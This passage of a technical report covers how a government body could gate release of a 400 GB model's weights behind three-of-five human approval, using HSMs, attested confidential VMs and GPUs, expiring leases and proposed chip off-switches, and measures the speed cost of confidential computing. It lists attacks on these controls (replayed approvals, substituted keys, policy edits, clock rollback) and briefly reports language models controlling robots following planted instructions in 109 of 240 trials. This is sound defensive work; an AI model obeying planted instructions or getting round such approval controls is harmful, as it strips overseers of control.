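8. **HSM to VM.** The HSM checks that three different approvers signed, that the deadline has not passed and that the nonce is unused. It also checks that the statement and the verifier's result name the same image and public key, and that the label on the weight key matches the model hash. It then marks the nonce as used, unwraps the weight key internally and encrypts it under the VM's public key. The key service delivers the result with the signed statement.

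9. **Inside the VM.** The loader checks the signatures, its own measurement and the expiry. It decrypts the weight key, loads the weights and computes their hash. If the hash matches, the serving program applies task list 3 and begins to accept requests.

Once the VM has loaded the weights, it no longer needs the weight key and should erase it. The enclave in *EigenAI* similarly erases its key after each task.

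The VM has to check the signed statement in the last step because the HSM can't enforce anything after it releases the key. The approved program must stop at 10:00 the next day and reject requests outside the task list. If the operator alone could set the program's purpose and expiry, the approvers' decision would not constrain the program.

Most of the 31 minutes went to waiting for people. If the VM crashes at 9:30, its private key is lost, and the approvers have to start again because any earlier approvals were for the old public key. The body could reduce these delays by asking approvers to be available for planned restarts.

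### Four requests that must fail

The body should first complete a valid release with a dummy weight key, and then change one thing at a time.

| Test | What the tester submits | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvals | A request with only two approvers' signatures, then the same request with one of the signatures repeated | The HSM's count of different approvers |
| Replayed approval | An exact copy of the request that succeeded | The HSM's record of used nonces |
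| Changed image | Approvals for release 14 with genuine attestation from release 13 | The HSM's comparison of measurements |
| Substituted public key | Genuine approvals and attestation, but the tester's public key as the recipient | The HSM's comparison of public keys |

A replay is less dangerous here than in a system whose approvals don't name a recipient, because only the original enclave can read the reply. But a replay could still let that enclave recover the weight key without a new vote after its lease had ended and it had erased the key.

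The tester should repeat the replay test on any spare HSM and after restoring a backup. If two HSMs keep separate records, each might accept the same approvals once. Having each HSM accept only the nonces it issued prevents this. A restored HSM should reject every nonce issued before the restoration.

For the changed-image test, release 13 should still be on the verifier's approved list. The verifier would reject an unknown image, so the test wouldn't show whether the HSM compares the two documents. A separate test should use an unknown image to check the verifier.

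An attacker could also substitute the public key earlier, by putting his own key into the draft statement before the approvers see it. The hash in the processor's report would then not match the key in the statement, so each approver's device should refuse to sign. The tester should try this on all five devices. Otherwise the HSM's refusal at the end could hide a faulty device that would approve anything the key service sent it.

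### Why the release policy needs its own quorum

These checks protect the key only if an attacker can't change the policy that requires them. In the attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, an intruder who controls one cloud administrator's account edits the key's policy so that he can decrypt the weights without breaking the encryption, forging an attestation or persuading any approver.

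If each person independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker has a 0.12% chance of having a route to the key under a three-of-five rule. Adding one administrator who can edit the policy raises that chance to 5.1%, so the three-of-five rule would then add almost nothing to the system's security.

Changing the policy should therefore take at least as many approvals as releasing the key. The policy includes the list of approved images, the list of approvers, the number of approvals required, the verifier's signing key and the code that performs the checks. An attacker who could replace the verifier's signing key with his own could approve a false attestation. The body could require four approvals for policy changes and delay them by two days, so the remaining approver has time to raise an alarm. Removing a flawed image from the approved list should still take effect at once.

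Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that an owner can eliminate the risk of policy edits by running a custom key service on its own machine. This removes the dependence on a cloud account, but the owner's administrators could still replace the service's software, so they need the same restriction.

Another approach is to divide control among organizations. Polygon, a blockchain company, says that independent organizations operate the key-service policies behind its wallet system, so neither Polygon nor its administrators can use customers' keys alone. For a government body, the organizations might be a court, an auditor and the ministry that runs the model, but dividing control would help only if they answered to different people.

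### What cloud key services can enforce today

AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) can check attestation before it uses a key. An enclave sends a signed attestation document with its request, and according to AWS, KMS encrypts its reply under the public key in that document. A sample policy from AWS allows decryption only if the hash of the enclave image matches the value in the policy. AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* describes similar conditions for whole virtual servers.

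These conditions don't cover the number of approvers or the contents of a GPU's report. The approved image could check the GPUs itself before requesting the key, and the service could rely on that check because the image's measurement covers the code that performs it. The image could check approvals the same way, but it could not safely keep a record of used approvals across a restart.

A customer could also add the attestation condition to one permission but leave a broader permission in the policy that allows decryption without attestation. AWS's default key policy, for example, gives the owning account full access to the key, including decryption. AWS suggests that customers can allow the account every action except decryption, but this still lets an administrator edit the policy, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example.

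In Azure's secure key release, a confidential VM obtains a signed token from an attestation service, and Azure's key service compares the token's claims with the key's release policy. If they match, the key service encrypts the key under a public key that the VM controls. Microsoft's sample policy requires a genuine AMD SEV-SNP processor and a compliant Azure VM, but it doesn't specify which software the VM must run. The accompanying instructions let only the chosen VM request the key, but the operator could still change the software in that VM and get the key. A container example in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* also checks a hash of the container configuration, which makes it a safer starting point.

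The token lasts for eight hours. If the body configures its attestation service at 9:00 to reject a flawed image, a token issued for that image at 8:59 remains valid until 16:59. To block key release before then, the body would also have to change the release policy or disable the key.

According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, a policy can combine conditions with "and" and "or" but can't count them. Someone could write a three-of-five rule as ten alternatives, one for each group of three, but the attestation token would have to list who had approved. Microsoft's sample policies include no claims about approvers or GPUs. Azure may accept tokens from another attestation server if they have the right format and a certificate from DigiCert. The government body could therefore build a server that checks the GPUs and the approvals, then issues a token. This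 would be a version of design B, and anyone who stole the server's signing key could bypass both checks.

Azure can also protect against a compromised administrator. *KeyReleasePolicy interface*, a programming reference, describes an option that makes a release policy permanent. The policy in Microsoft's sample is not permanent. With the option on, no administrator could weaken the policy, but the body would need a new Azure key for every new enclave image. It would also have to re-encrypt the weight key for the new Azure key, and it should require the quorum's approval for that step.

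Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is open-source software for running one service on several TEEs. The service's members vote on changes such as admitting a new member or accepting a new version of the code. A program called the constitution determines which votes are enough, so the body could require approval from three or four of five members. The machines keep copies of a shared, signed record, which makes it harder for one operator to restart the service from an old state.

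CCF solves the policy problem better than AWS KMS or Azure's key release, but it isn't a finished key service for AI models. Members vote on changes to the service, but CCF doesn't automatically require a vote each time a key is used. The body would have to write an application that collects three approvals for each release and checks the attestation evidence from the server's processor and GPU. The body should also check how many votes are needed to change the constitution, since a threshold below three would let fewer members rewrite every other rule.

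### Does any public system combine all the parts?

For a model as large as 400 GB, none of these systems combines approval of each release by several people, attestation of both the processor and the GPUs, and a quorum for policy changes. Turnkey comes closest on approvals, because separate groups control the code and the key. But it lists AWS Nitro Enclaves as its only working cloud platform, with Google's and Microsoft's confidential VMs still at the research stage, and it lists no GPU platform. *EnclaveX* covers GPUs, but its service releases secrets after attestation under a policy, and the paper doesn't describe a vote.

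An earlier project applied the idea directly to AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration, developed with Mithril Security, of how a "custodian" could lease a model to a borrower who ran it on the borrower's own hardware. An enclave hid the weights, reported the borrower's usage and included an off-switch the borrower could not remove. The demonstration had one custodian instead of a quorum and ran on Intel processors without GPUs. Its developers said it was not necessarily ready to deploy because of its speed and known hardware attacks.

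Products from the key-management company Fortanix and the open-source project dstack may come closer. Both work on key release to attested enclaves, so a buyer should ask whether either can require several people's approval for each release to a GPU server. The NIST (2026) program for a July workshop included a talk by two speakers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise on protecting AI workloads with TEEs and "multi-party attestation". That phrase could mean checks by several automated verifiers, which would not require human approval.

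The government body can buy an HSM, a confidential GPU server and attestation software today, but it would probably have to write the code that compares the approvals with the attestation and pay for an independent review of that code.

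## Keeping a loaded model dependent on approval

The HSM can't enforce anything once it has released the weight key, and attestation usually happens only at startup. If the government body's approvers later change their minds, they can block or even destroy the wrapping key. This stops the model from starting again, but the copy already in GPU memory keeps answering any request that the serving program accepts.

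For approvers to keep control, the running program has to keep requiring their approval. It can require a lease that the quorum must keep renewing, or signatures on particular commands. Both checks run as software inside the enclave. Some researchers want to build a similar check into the AI chip.

### Why a stop order is not enough

Approvers can't rely on sending the enclave a signed order to stop, because the operator controls the server's network connection and can drop the message. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a permission that expires is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner can block any stop signal. The enclave must therefore treat a missing renewal as a refusal, so that blocking messages makes the model stop.

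The drawback is that anyone who can cut the connection can take the model offline. A translation service can probably tolerate this, but a service that dispatches ambulances might not be able to. Renewals don't have to travel over the network, though. Their signatures protect them from changes, so a courier could bring one on a USB stick.

### How a lease works

Trach, Faqeh and colleagues (2021), in *T-Lease*, call the party that issues a lease the granter and the party that uses it the holder. Here the quorum is the granter, acting through the HSM, and the enclave is the holder. The enclave image contains the HSM's public key, so the program can recognize a genuine renewal. The first lease arrives with the weight key and ends at 10:00 the next day. Renewal then works as follows:

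1. At 8:00 the next morning, the serving program creates a nonce and asks to continue until 10:00 the following day. It attaches new attestation reports that contain the nonce.
2. The verifier compares the reports with its current list. If the body has removed this image since yesterday, the verifier rejects the request.
3. Three approvers check the renewal on their own devices and sign it. It has the same fields as the original approval statement.
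4. The HSM counts the signatures, compares the statement with the verifier's result and signs the renewal. It doesn't send the weight key again.
5. The program checks the HSM's signature, the nonce and its own public key, and then extends the lease.
6. If no valid renewal has arrived by 10:00, the program rejects new requests, cancels those in progress, overwrites the weights in memory and shuts down the VM.

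Running the model again then requires a complete key release with a new vote. The new attestation reports only show what the VM loaded at startup, so they don't reveal whether an attacker has broken into the program since then.

The operator can also pause the VM at 9:59, which prevents the program from erasing anything. The weights then stay in GPU memory as long as the operator keeps the server powered, and only the hardware's isolation protects them. When the VM resumes, the program should read the clock and stop. A lease therefore limits how long the model can run, but it can't guarantee that the weights have been erased.

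### Choosing the length of the lease

The table compares three lease lengths under a three-of-five rule, at 50 requests a second.

| Lease | Signatures needed per day | Longest the model can run after approvers decide to stop it | Requests in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3 | 24 hours | 4.32 million |
| 8 hours | 9 | 8 hours | 1.44 million |
| 1 hour | 72 | 1 hour | 180,000 |

The third column assumes that each renewal arrives just as the old lease ends. If approvers sign at 8:00 for a lease that runs until 10:00 the next day, they can't stop the model until the lease ends 26 hours later. The two-hour margin keeps the service running when an approver is late, but it also delays the effect of a refusal.

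The body could enforce a one-hour limit with only three signatures a day. Each morning, three approvers would authorize the HSM to sign as many as 24 one-hour renewals automatically. Any one approver could order it to stop, and three would be needed to resume. The programmable HSM that the body already needs could run this rule. But whoever controls the HSM's network connection could block a stop order, so the operator must not control that connection. The server also needs to reach the HSM every hour, so even a short network failure could stop the model.

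A lease can limit how much a model is used as well as for how long. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, combines an expiry date with a computing budget in one signed license. The government body could cap its daily lease at five million requests, slightly above normal use. The cap would stop an operator from running far more work than usual, and it would still end the lease if someone slowed the clock. It wouldn't prevent small-scale misuse, since one request may be enough to draw up a list of opponents.

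### A clock the operator cannot turn back

An operator who can set the enclave's clock can make a lease last indefinitely. This is easy on an ordinary virtual machine, because the host supplies the time. Processors also have a time-stamp counter, which increases at a fixed rate, but *TriHaRd* (2025) explains that a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can shift or rescale the value each virtual machine reads.

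Confidential VMs are better protected. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) reports that Intel TDX detects a hypervisor that shifts the counter and returns an error when the VM tries to resume. AMD's SecureTSC keeps a VM's counter increasing steadily even if the hypervisor changes its own. The approved image must take its time from this protected counter, not the host's clock, and on AMD servers the body should confirm that SecureTSC is on.

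Older enclaves based on Intel SGX, which protect one program instead of a whole VM, have no equivalent. One substitute is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own timer. But the operating system relays the chip's replies and can delay them, and Bettinger and colleagues note that the chip's owner can make its timer run up to 32.5% slow, which would stretch a 24-hour lease to about 35.5 hours. They also attacked Triad, a system in which several SGX enclaves share the time. An attacker could make an enclave's clock run slow or fast by delaying selected messages while the enclave was calibrating it.

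A protected counter measures elapsed time but doesn't give the time of day, so the program has to get that from the HSM. It can send a nonce, which the HSM signs together with the current time. Because the operator might delay the reply, the program should treat the signed time as the time when it sent the nonce. If the reply takes ten minutes, the program's clock will be up to ten minutes fast and the lease will end early. This satisfies the main condition in *T-Lease*, that the holder must never treat a lease as active after the granter considers it over. An administrator who could set back the HSM's clock would defeat this arrangement, so changing that clock should also need the quorum's approval.

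The operator could still pause the VM after the program has checked the lease but before it sends an answer, so that the answer goes out after the lease has expired. Trach and colleagues prevented this with an Intel feature called TSX, which cancels an operation if anything interrupts it, but Bettinger and colleagues describe TSX as deprecated. A few late answers matter much less to the government body than a lease that never ends.

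### A record of used approvals

The program must also reject approvals it has already accepted. Recording them on disk has the same weakness as a key service in a TEE, because the operator can restart the VM from an old copy of the disk. *Rollbaccine* (2025), a study of such attacks, explains that the restarted program can't distinguish this rollback from an ordinary crash. Its example is an enclave that counts wrong password guesses, where an attacker gets unlimited guesses by repeatedly restoring the disk. Someone could use one approved command repeatedly in the same way.

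The simplest remedy is to keep the record only in the enclave's protected memory. The program accepts an approval only if it contains a nonce the program has created since it started. A restart erases the record, but the restarted program rejects all the old approvals because they contain old nonces and the old public key.

A rule that spans restarts, such as a limit of ten searches of the population register each month, needs a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down, because memory doesn't survive a restart. *CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting enclave storage, reports that the counters in TPMs are slow and wear out quickly. It uses a type of flash memory with built-in replay protection, which is faster and lasts longer. The government body could instead keep the monthly count in its HSM, because only a few commands would need the count.

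### Approving a single command

For the few commands that need their own vote, software inside the enclave checks the approvers' signatures before the model receives the request. Suppose an official wants to search the population register for everyone living in a flood zone. The software combines the exact text of the request, a hash of each attached file, the model's settings, a nonce and an expiry time into one message. Each approver's device displays the request and signs the message, so changing even one word afterwards invalidates the signatures. The software then checks the three signatures, the nonce and the expiry time, as the HSM does at key release, and passes the command to the model.

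*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes a short program that counts the signatures approving a firmware update. It skips unknown signers, ignores a second signature from the same person, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. It doesn't check a nonce or an expiry time, so anyone reusing it to approve commands would have to add both.

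The signed message also needs an exact format. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a similar check for robots that language models control. The same request must always produce the same bytes, or genuine signatures may fail verification. The signed data also begins with a fixed tag for its type. In the government body's system, such a tag would prevent someone from presenting an approval for a lease as an approval for a command.

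Their check runs outside the language model, because text that the model reads can mislead it. In 240 trials with two models, attackers tried to change a robot's approved task by planting false instructions. The models followed the instructions 109 times, and the check blocked every resulting action. Blocking them was fairly easy, because the check compared fixed fields such as the destination. A request in ordinary language has no such fields, so the approvers have to sign its full text.

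If the model writes its own database query, signing the official's request doesn't cover that query. The query might retrieve more data than the official requested, especially if an attached file contains hidden instructions. A second check between the model and the register should therefore require three signatures on the exact query.

*I-HITL* (2026) examines how a service can know that a person approved an AI agent's action. The service must accept an honest person's approval, and nobody should be able to make it accept an approval that the person didn't give. The paper proves that no protocol involving only the person, the service and the platform running the agent can meet both conditions. The person also needs a trusted device outside the agent's control. Common authenticator apps and hardware wallets don't meet the paper's requirements for that device, but a prototype called Countersign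 does. It uses the security hardware in Android phones and iPhones, and the user approves each action with a button press or a biometric check. The government body could give each of its five approvers a phone set up this way, but it would still need software to count their approvals.

### Off-switches built into the chip

An attacker who controls the serving program can skip the lease and signature checks, because they are part of that program. A check in the GPU itself would still work.

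Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes adding thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, to each chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition or routing data. The block creates a random nonce, which the chip's owner sends to an authorizer. The authorizer signs the nonce and returns it as a license. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit, then adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

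A block needs about 9,000 logic gates, or fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

The allowance counts operations instead of hours. If it covers one day at full speed, the chip can run for two days at half speed after the authorizer refuses to renew. An operator could also leave the chip idle and save up the allowance. Petrie and Aarne recognize this risk for any license based on a cycle counter and suggest requiring reports of how much the chip has run.

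Petrie leaves open who should authorize chips, but mentions national regulators and groups of countries as options. He recommends keeping the signing keys in HSMs and requiring several independent parties to take part in each use, so a quorum could hold the keys. The approvers couldn't sign every license by hand, because eight GPUs with 10,000 blocks each would need 80,000 signatures per renewal. Instead, three approvers could sign one list of nonces, and the HSM could then produce the licenses.

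That quorum would probably belong to a regulator or an international group, so the government body's five approvers would control only the model, not the chips. The public key is part of the chip's physical design, so every chip made from that design has the same authorizer. Petrie suggests different keys for different batches, but a manufacturer is unlikely to make a separate batch for a customer who needs eight GPUs. The license also permits any computation, and Petrie leaves licenses for particular models to future work.

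The off-switch exists only as a design. Petrie expects such chips to take years to make and to require help from the leading chip designers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rates embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that switching off a whole chip is often too drastic, because it also stops other work on the same system. This is a serious problem for a cloud provider with many customers, but a minor one for a server that runs a single model. A less drastic option, which Ansari attributes to RAND, would slow an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal performance. That might be too weak for the government body, because a model that normally answers 50 requests a second could still answer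 about 43,000 a day.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put the check in a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold both and could disable the chip if someone tried to open it. Since this processor is programmable, it could enforce more detailed rules than an off-switch. Petrie and colleagues describe licenses that expire, licenses for one specific action and licenses that a majority of a group of governments must sign. In principle, the same processor could check that three of the government body's five approvers had given their approval.

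Changes to the rules would also need signatures from k of n parties. Owners might refuse to install a stricter rule, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that each license specify the oldest software version it permits. With three-month licenses, an owner could delay an update by up to three months. If the processor has a secure clock, licenses can also be delivered over a one-way link that lets no data out. The off-switch design can't use such a link because each chip has to send out its nonces.

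Some versions of the proposal include a minimum set of permitted uses that no authority can withdraw, which would limit the power of whoever issues the licenses. Petrie and colleagues suggest that this set could cover clusters too small to be highly dangerous. The government body's model runs on only eight GPUs, so it might keep running after every approver had refused, depending on where the authorities set the size limit.

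Ansari finds the single guarantee processor easier to protect physically than thousands of scattered blocks, but warns that it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much the processor would slow the chip.

FlexHEGs are slightly further along than off-switches, though still far from a product. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described work on a demonstration unit made of standard parts for under $5,000, which was not meant to meet all the security requirements. A later prototype measures a chip's power use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still called flexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules", and Ansari puts them in the same category as off-switches. He rates joint cryptographic control of training runs lower, as "speculative", partly because nobody has settled what happens when a signatory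 doesn't respond. A three-of-five rule would partly solve that problem, since approval would still be possible with two approvers unreachable.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that outside developers could build a working version for $10 million to $100 million and deploy it within two to four years if it fits easily into existing servers. If manufacturers have to build it into new chips, they expect 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips replace older ones in frontier AI development.

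New firmware for existing GPUs would be faster, and it could require occasional authorization from a regulator or the manufacturer. But GPUs accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, so the government body would need NVIDIA's help. The firmware would also be easier to attack, because a carefully timed voltage change during startup can make some chips accept unsigned firmware. Until a manufacturer offers one of these options, the body has to enforce its lease in the enclave's software.

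## Measuring the cost in speed and operation

The quorum check uses almost no computing time because the HSM handles only one short key and a few signatures per release. Confidential mode slows the GPU server more noticeably, and approvals, restarts and the loss of debugging tools take up staff time.

### Where confidential mode loses time

Calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8% of its normal speed on an NVIDIA B300. The slowdown comes mostly from transfers between the processor and the GPU, which fell from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s because the data has to pass through an encrypted staging buffer. The model therefore takes longer to load, but slower transfers matter less afterwards, because the weights stay in GPU memory and each new token moves only a few kilobytes.

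The processor also has to submit each piece of work to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that a submission took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. The extra 12 microseconds don't depend on the amount of work, so they add about 1% to a task that takes a millisecond but 60% to one that takes 20 microseconds.

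In a test with a nine-billion-parameter model, the serving program, vLLM, made about 185 submissions per step, in which the model produces one token for every active request. At 12 microseconds each, the delays added 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5 milliseconds. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

Serving programs can reduce this loss with CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU operations and replay them with one command. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, a step with 181 separate submissions took 2.41 times as long with confidential mode on as with it off. Recording the whole step as one graph reduced the ratio to 1.04. Real serving programs often record only parts of a step, so they gain less.

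Confidential mode can also make the serving program wait after each step while the GPU copies the new tokens back to the processor. Normally, the program prepares the next step during that copy. Moving the copy to a separate thread removes most of the wait. In Asad and Grunseid's test on one GPU, this and related changes cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as with confidential mode off.

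Confidential computing adds a further delay when a model is split across several GPUs. Verma and Drean measured an extra 10 to 15 microseconds for each small exchange between Blackwell GPUs (*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, 2026). Hopper GPUs had nearly the same delay although they don't encrypt this traffic, so encryption can't be the main cause.

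### NVIDIA's test on a model of about 400 GB

In 2026 NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on an HGX B300 server with Intel TDX. NVIDIA stored the weights in FP8, which uses one byte per weight, so the model takes up about 397 GB, almost the same as the government body's model. It ran the model with confidential mode on and off at loads of 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, keeping everything else the same. Each answer was 1,024 tokens long.

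| Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost, 1,024-token inputs | Throughput lost, 8,192-token inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA's 14 results average about 96% of normal performance, and only two reach the 98% claimed in its headline. The wording in the text, "up to 98%", is closer to the data, although the best result was 99%.

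A 7.5% loss leaves 92.5% of the original output, so restoring the original output takes 8.1% more GPUs (1 ÷ 0.925 = 1.081). An owner with 100 GPUs would need nine more. The government body's eight-GPU server would need about two-thirds of a GPU more, which can't be added, so the body would have to use spare capacity or accept a lower maximum request rate. If the server could handle at most 50 requests a second before, it would now handle about 46.

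NVIDIA also measured the time to first token, the wait before an answer begins, but left the results out of its table. A buyer should ask for them, because users can wait longer even when throughput stays high. The test ran without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up communication between GPUs. An owner who normally uses that option should turn it on in the comparison run with confidential mode off, or the measured loss may be too small.

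### Why other measurements range from 1% to almost 50%

Asad and Grunseid tested the same Qwen model on eight B200 GPUs with 256-token answers. Throughput fell by 11.1% with inputs of about 4,000 tokens and by 1.9% with about 32,000. They had turned off some features they recommend, so these losses may be somewhat higher than in normal use.

For another model, MiniMax-M2.7, the loss depended heavily on the length of the answer. With 1,024-token inputs, it was 14.4% for 256-token answers and about 3% for 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange large amounts of encrypted data while the model reads a prompt and much less for each token of the answer, so a longer answer spreads the initial overhead over more tokens. The 3% figure is more reliable because it comes from two sets of five runs in each mode, while the 14.4% figure comes from single runs, which varied by about two percentage points.

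The government body's translations would be about as long as the original documents, which should keep its losses low. A service that reads long documents and answers "yes" or "no" could lose much more.

Using fewer GPUs for each copy of the model can also reduce the loss of speed. MiniMax-M2.7 lost only 1.5% on four GPUs, which produced 94% as much output as eight. A B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, so four could hold a 400 GB model with room for working data. The government body could test two four-GPU copies on its server against one eight-GPU copy. But if each copy ran in its own confidential VM, each would need its own key release.

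Software that hasn't been adapted to confidential mode loses far more speed. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on eight B300 GPUs with an unmodified version of vLLM. The delay between tokens rose by 118% with one request at a time, and by 49% with 32 at a time and long prompts. Throughput fell by 30% to 48%. With TensorRT-LLM, which NVIDIA has adapted to confidential mode, the delay rose by as little as 1% in some tests.

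Yin and Wang also found losses on B300 hardware ranging from 1.1% for a service with a low, fixed request rate to 27.6% for a model running at full load. In one test, turning off vLLM's "async scheduling" raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 when confidential mode was off. This setting normally speeds up the program by overlapping copies with other work, but confidential mode prevents the overlap. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence for large differences than for small ones.

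Speculative decoding, another common way to speed up a model, can also become less useful. It guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, which requires more communication between the processor and the GPU. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

All three groups work for companies that offer confidential computing, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the losses are manageable. But they also published large losses, and they agree that the software and workload matter more than the GPU's calculating speed. With adapted software and answers of at least 1,000 tokens, the government body could reasonably plan for a loss of 3% to 8% and then test its own workload.

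### Training loses more than inference

If the body also trains its model in confidential mode, it should expect training to slow down more, because GPUs exchange much more data during training. Asad and Grunseid measured slowdowns of 11% to 13% for two models on eight B200s, and 24% for one of the models when it used FP8. Verma and Drean found that full fine-tuning lost 18% of its throughput on eight H200s and 21% on eight B300s. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, lost about 30% on both. LoRA needs less calculation per step but much of the same coordination, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of each step.

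*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger slowdowns, with training on four GPUs taking 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. NVIDIA hadn't yet released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so the researchers imitated the encryption with their own software. The later tests on real hardware are a much better guide.

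### What the H100 tests found

In early research on the H100, Zhu, Yin and colleagues attributed most of the performance loss to data transfer (*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, 2024). *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured throughput losses of 4% to 8%, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré found that larger models also lost less, with a 22% loss for a three-billion-parameter model and 0.3% for one with 32 billion.

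Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested switching between models by repeatedly loading different ones onto one H100. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher with confidential mode off, so turning it on cut throughput by 31% to 41%. A body that switched models this way would also need the keys released again at each switch, unless the enclave kept them.

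Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, reported throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models. They calculated these percentages by dividing the difference by the throughput with confidential computing on. Dividing by the throughput with it off, as is usual, gives drops of 15.0% and 17.5%.

They also reported that the time to first token rose by 22% and 28%, but requests probably spent most of that time queued at an overloaded server. For the smaller model, the test sent ten requests a second to a server that completed at most 1.54 a second in another of their experiments. When they instead kept a fixed number of requests active, near full load, the increase was at most 10%.

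The larger model also reached its limit sooner in confidential mode. With 32 active requests, half of the users waited more than 20.8 seconds for the first token, compared with 2.9 seconds in normal mode. A modest loss of throughput can cause a much longer wait if it pushes a busy server past its limit. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity for similar single-H100 systems.

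The percentage losses measured on the H100 may be too low for newer hardware. Verma and Drean found larger losses on Blackwell, where submissions slow down more and confidential mode disables a feature that lets the switches between GPUs do some of the arithmetic. A faster GPU also finishes its calculations sooner, so a fixed communication delay takes up a larger share of the total time.

### How long 400 GB takes to load

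At Yin and Wang's transfer rate of 11.3 GB/s, 400 GB would take about 36 seconds to reach the GPU, compared with seven seconds in normal mode. Real loaders are slower than the transfer rate alone suggests. Yin and Wang tested several by loading a 59 GiB (about 63 GB) model onto one B300 in confidential mode, and the table scales their results to 400 GB.

| Loading method | Measured time for 63 GB | Estimated time for 400 GB |
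|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default loader | 287 seconds | 30 minutes |
| The same loader with eight threads | 57 seconds | 6 minutes |
| fastsafetensors, a faster loader | 36 seconds | 4 minutes |
| A loader built for confidential mode | 8.4 seconds | 53 seconds |

The fastest loader prepares several encrypted channels in advance and uses them in parallel. Yin and Wang describe the difference between 287 and 8.4 seconds as a 34-fold slowdown, but both times are in confidential mode, so the ratio shows how much a better loader helps rather than how much confidential mode slows loading.

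An eight-GPU server could load the weights faster than these estimates, because each GPU has its own encrypted connection. Eight connections at 10 GB/s each could deliver the weights in five seconds if no other part of the server were slower. But the loader must also read the file from storage, decrypt it with the weight key and compute its hash. Asad and Grunseid give 13.9 GB/s as the limit for one processor core. At that rate, decryption alone would take 29 seconds, so the loader should divide it among several cores.

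### Patches, debugging and restarts

Every patch changes the image's measurement and so requires a new review, approval and restart. Moving from monthly to weekly releases would raise the approvers' review time from 288 to 1,248 person-hours a year. Combining routine patches into a monthly release saves time but leaves known flaws in place for longer.

Performance fixes add to this work. NVIDIA's test used a released version of SGLang plus two code changes, one to SGLang and one to the FlashInfer library. An owner who wants similar speed may have to approve such changes before they reach a regular release. Even turning off async scheduling in vLLM could require a new approval if the setting is part of the measured image. The body could avoid this by building an image that accepts a short list of reviewed settings and rejects all others.

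Confidential mode also prevents engineers from profiling the GPU's work in detail and restricts its event timers. Asad and Grunseid found that these timers could return negative times. Some programs use them to choose the fastest version of an operation, so they may choose a slow one without reporting an error. Engineers can still measure total throughput and profile software on the CPU.

For anything more detailed, the body needs a test server with a dummy model and the GPU in debugging mode, a mode that fails attestation. A fault that appears only with the real model will be harder to find. The body should decide in advance which error messages may leave the enclave, since a full memory dump could contain weights or confidential documents.

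A restart can take much longer than loading the model because it may have to wait for approvers. Biderman and colleagues found that attestation took two to six seconds, and with a good loader the model could be ready within a few minutes of approval. But if enough approvers are available only from 8:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, a server that crashes at a random time would wait almost 14 hours for them on average, and a crash on Friday evening could stop the model until Monday. One crash a month would then keep the model offline for about 165 hours a year, or 1.9% of the time.

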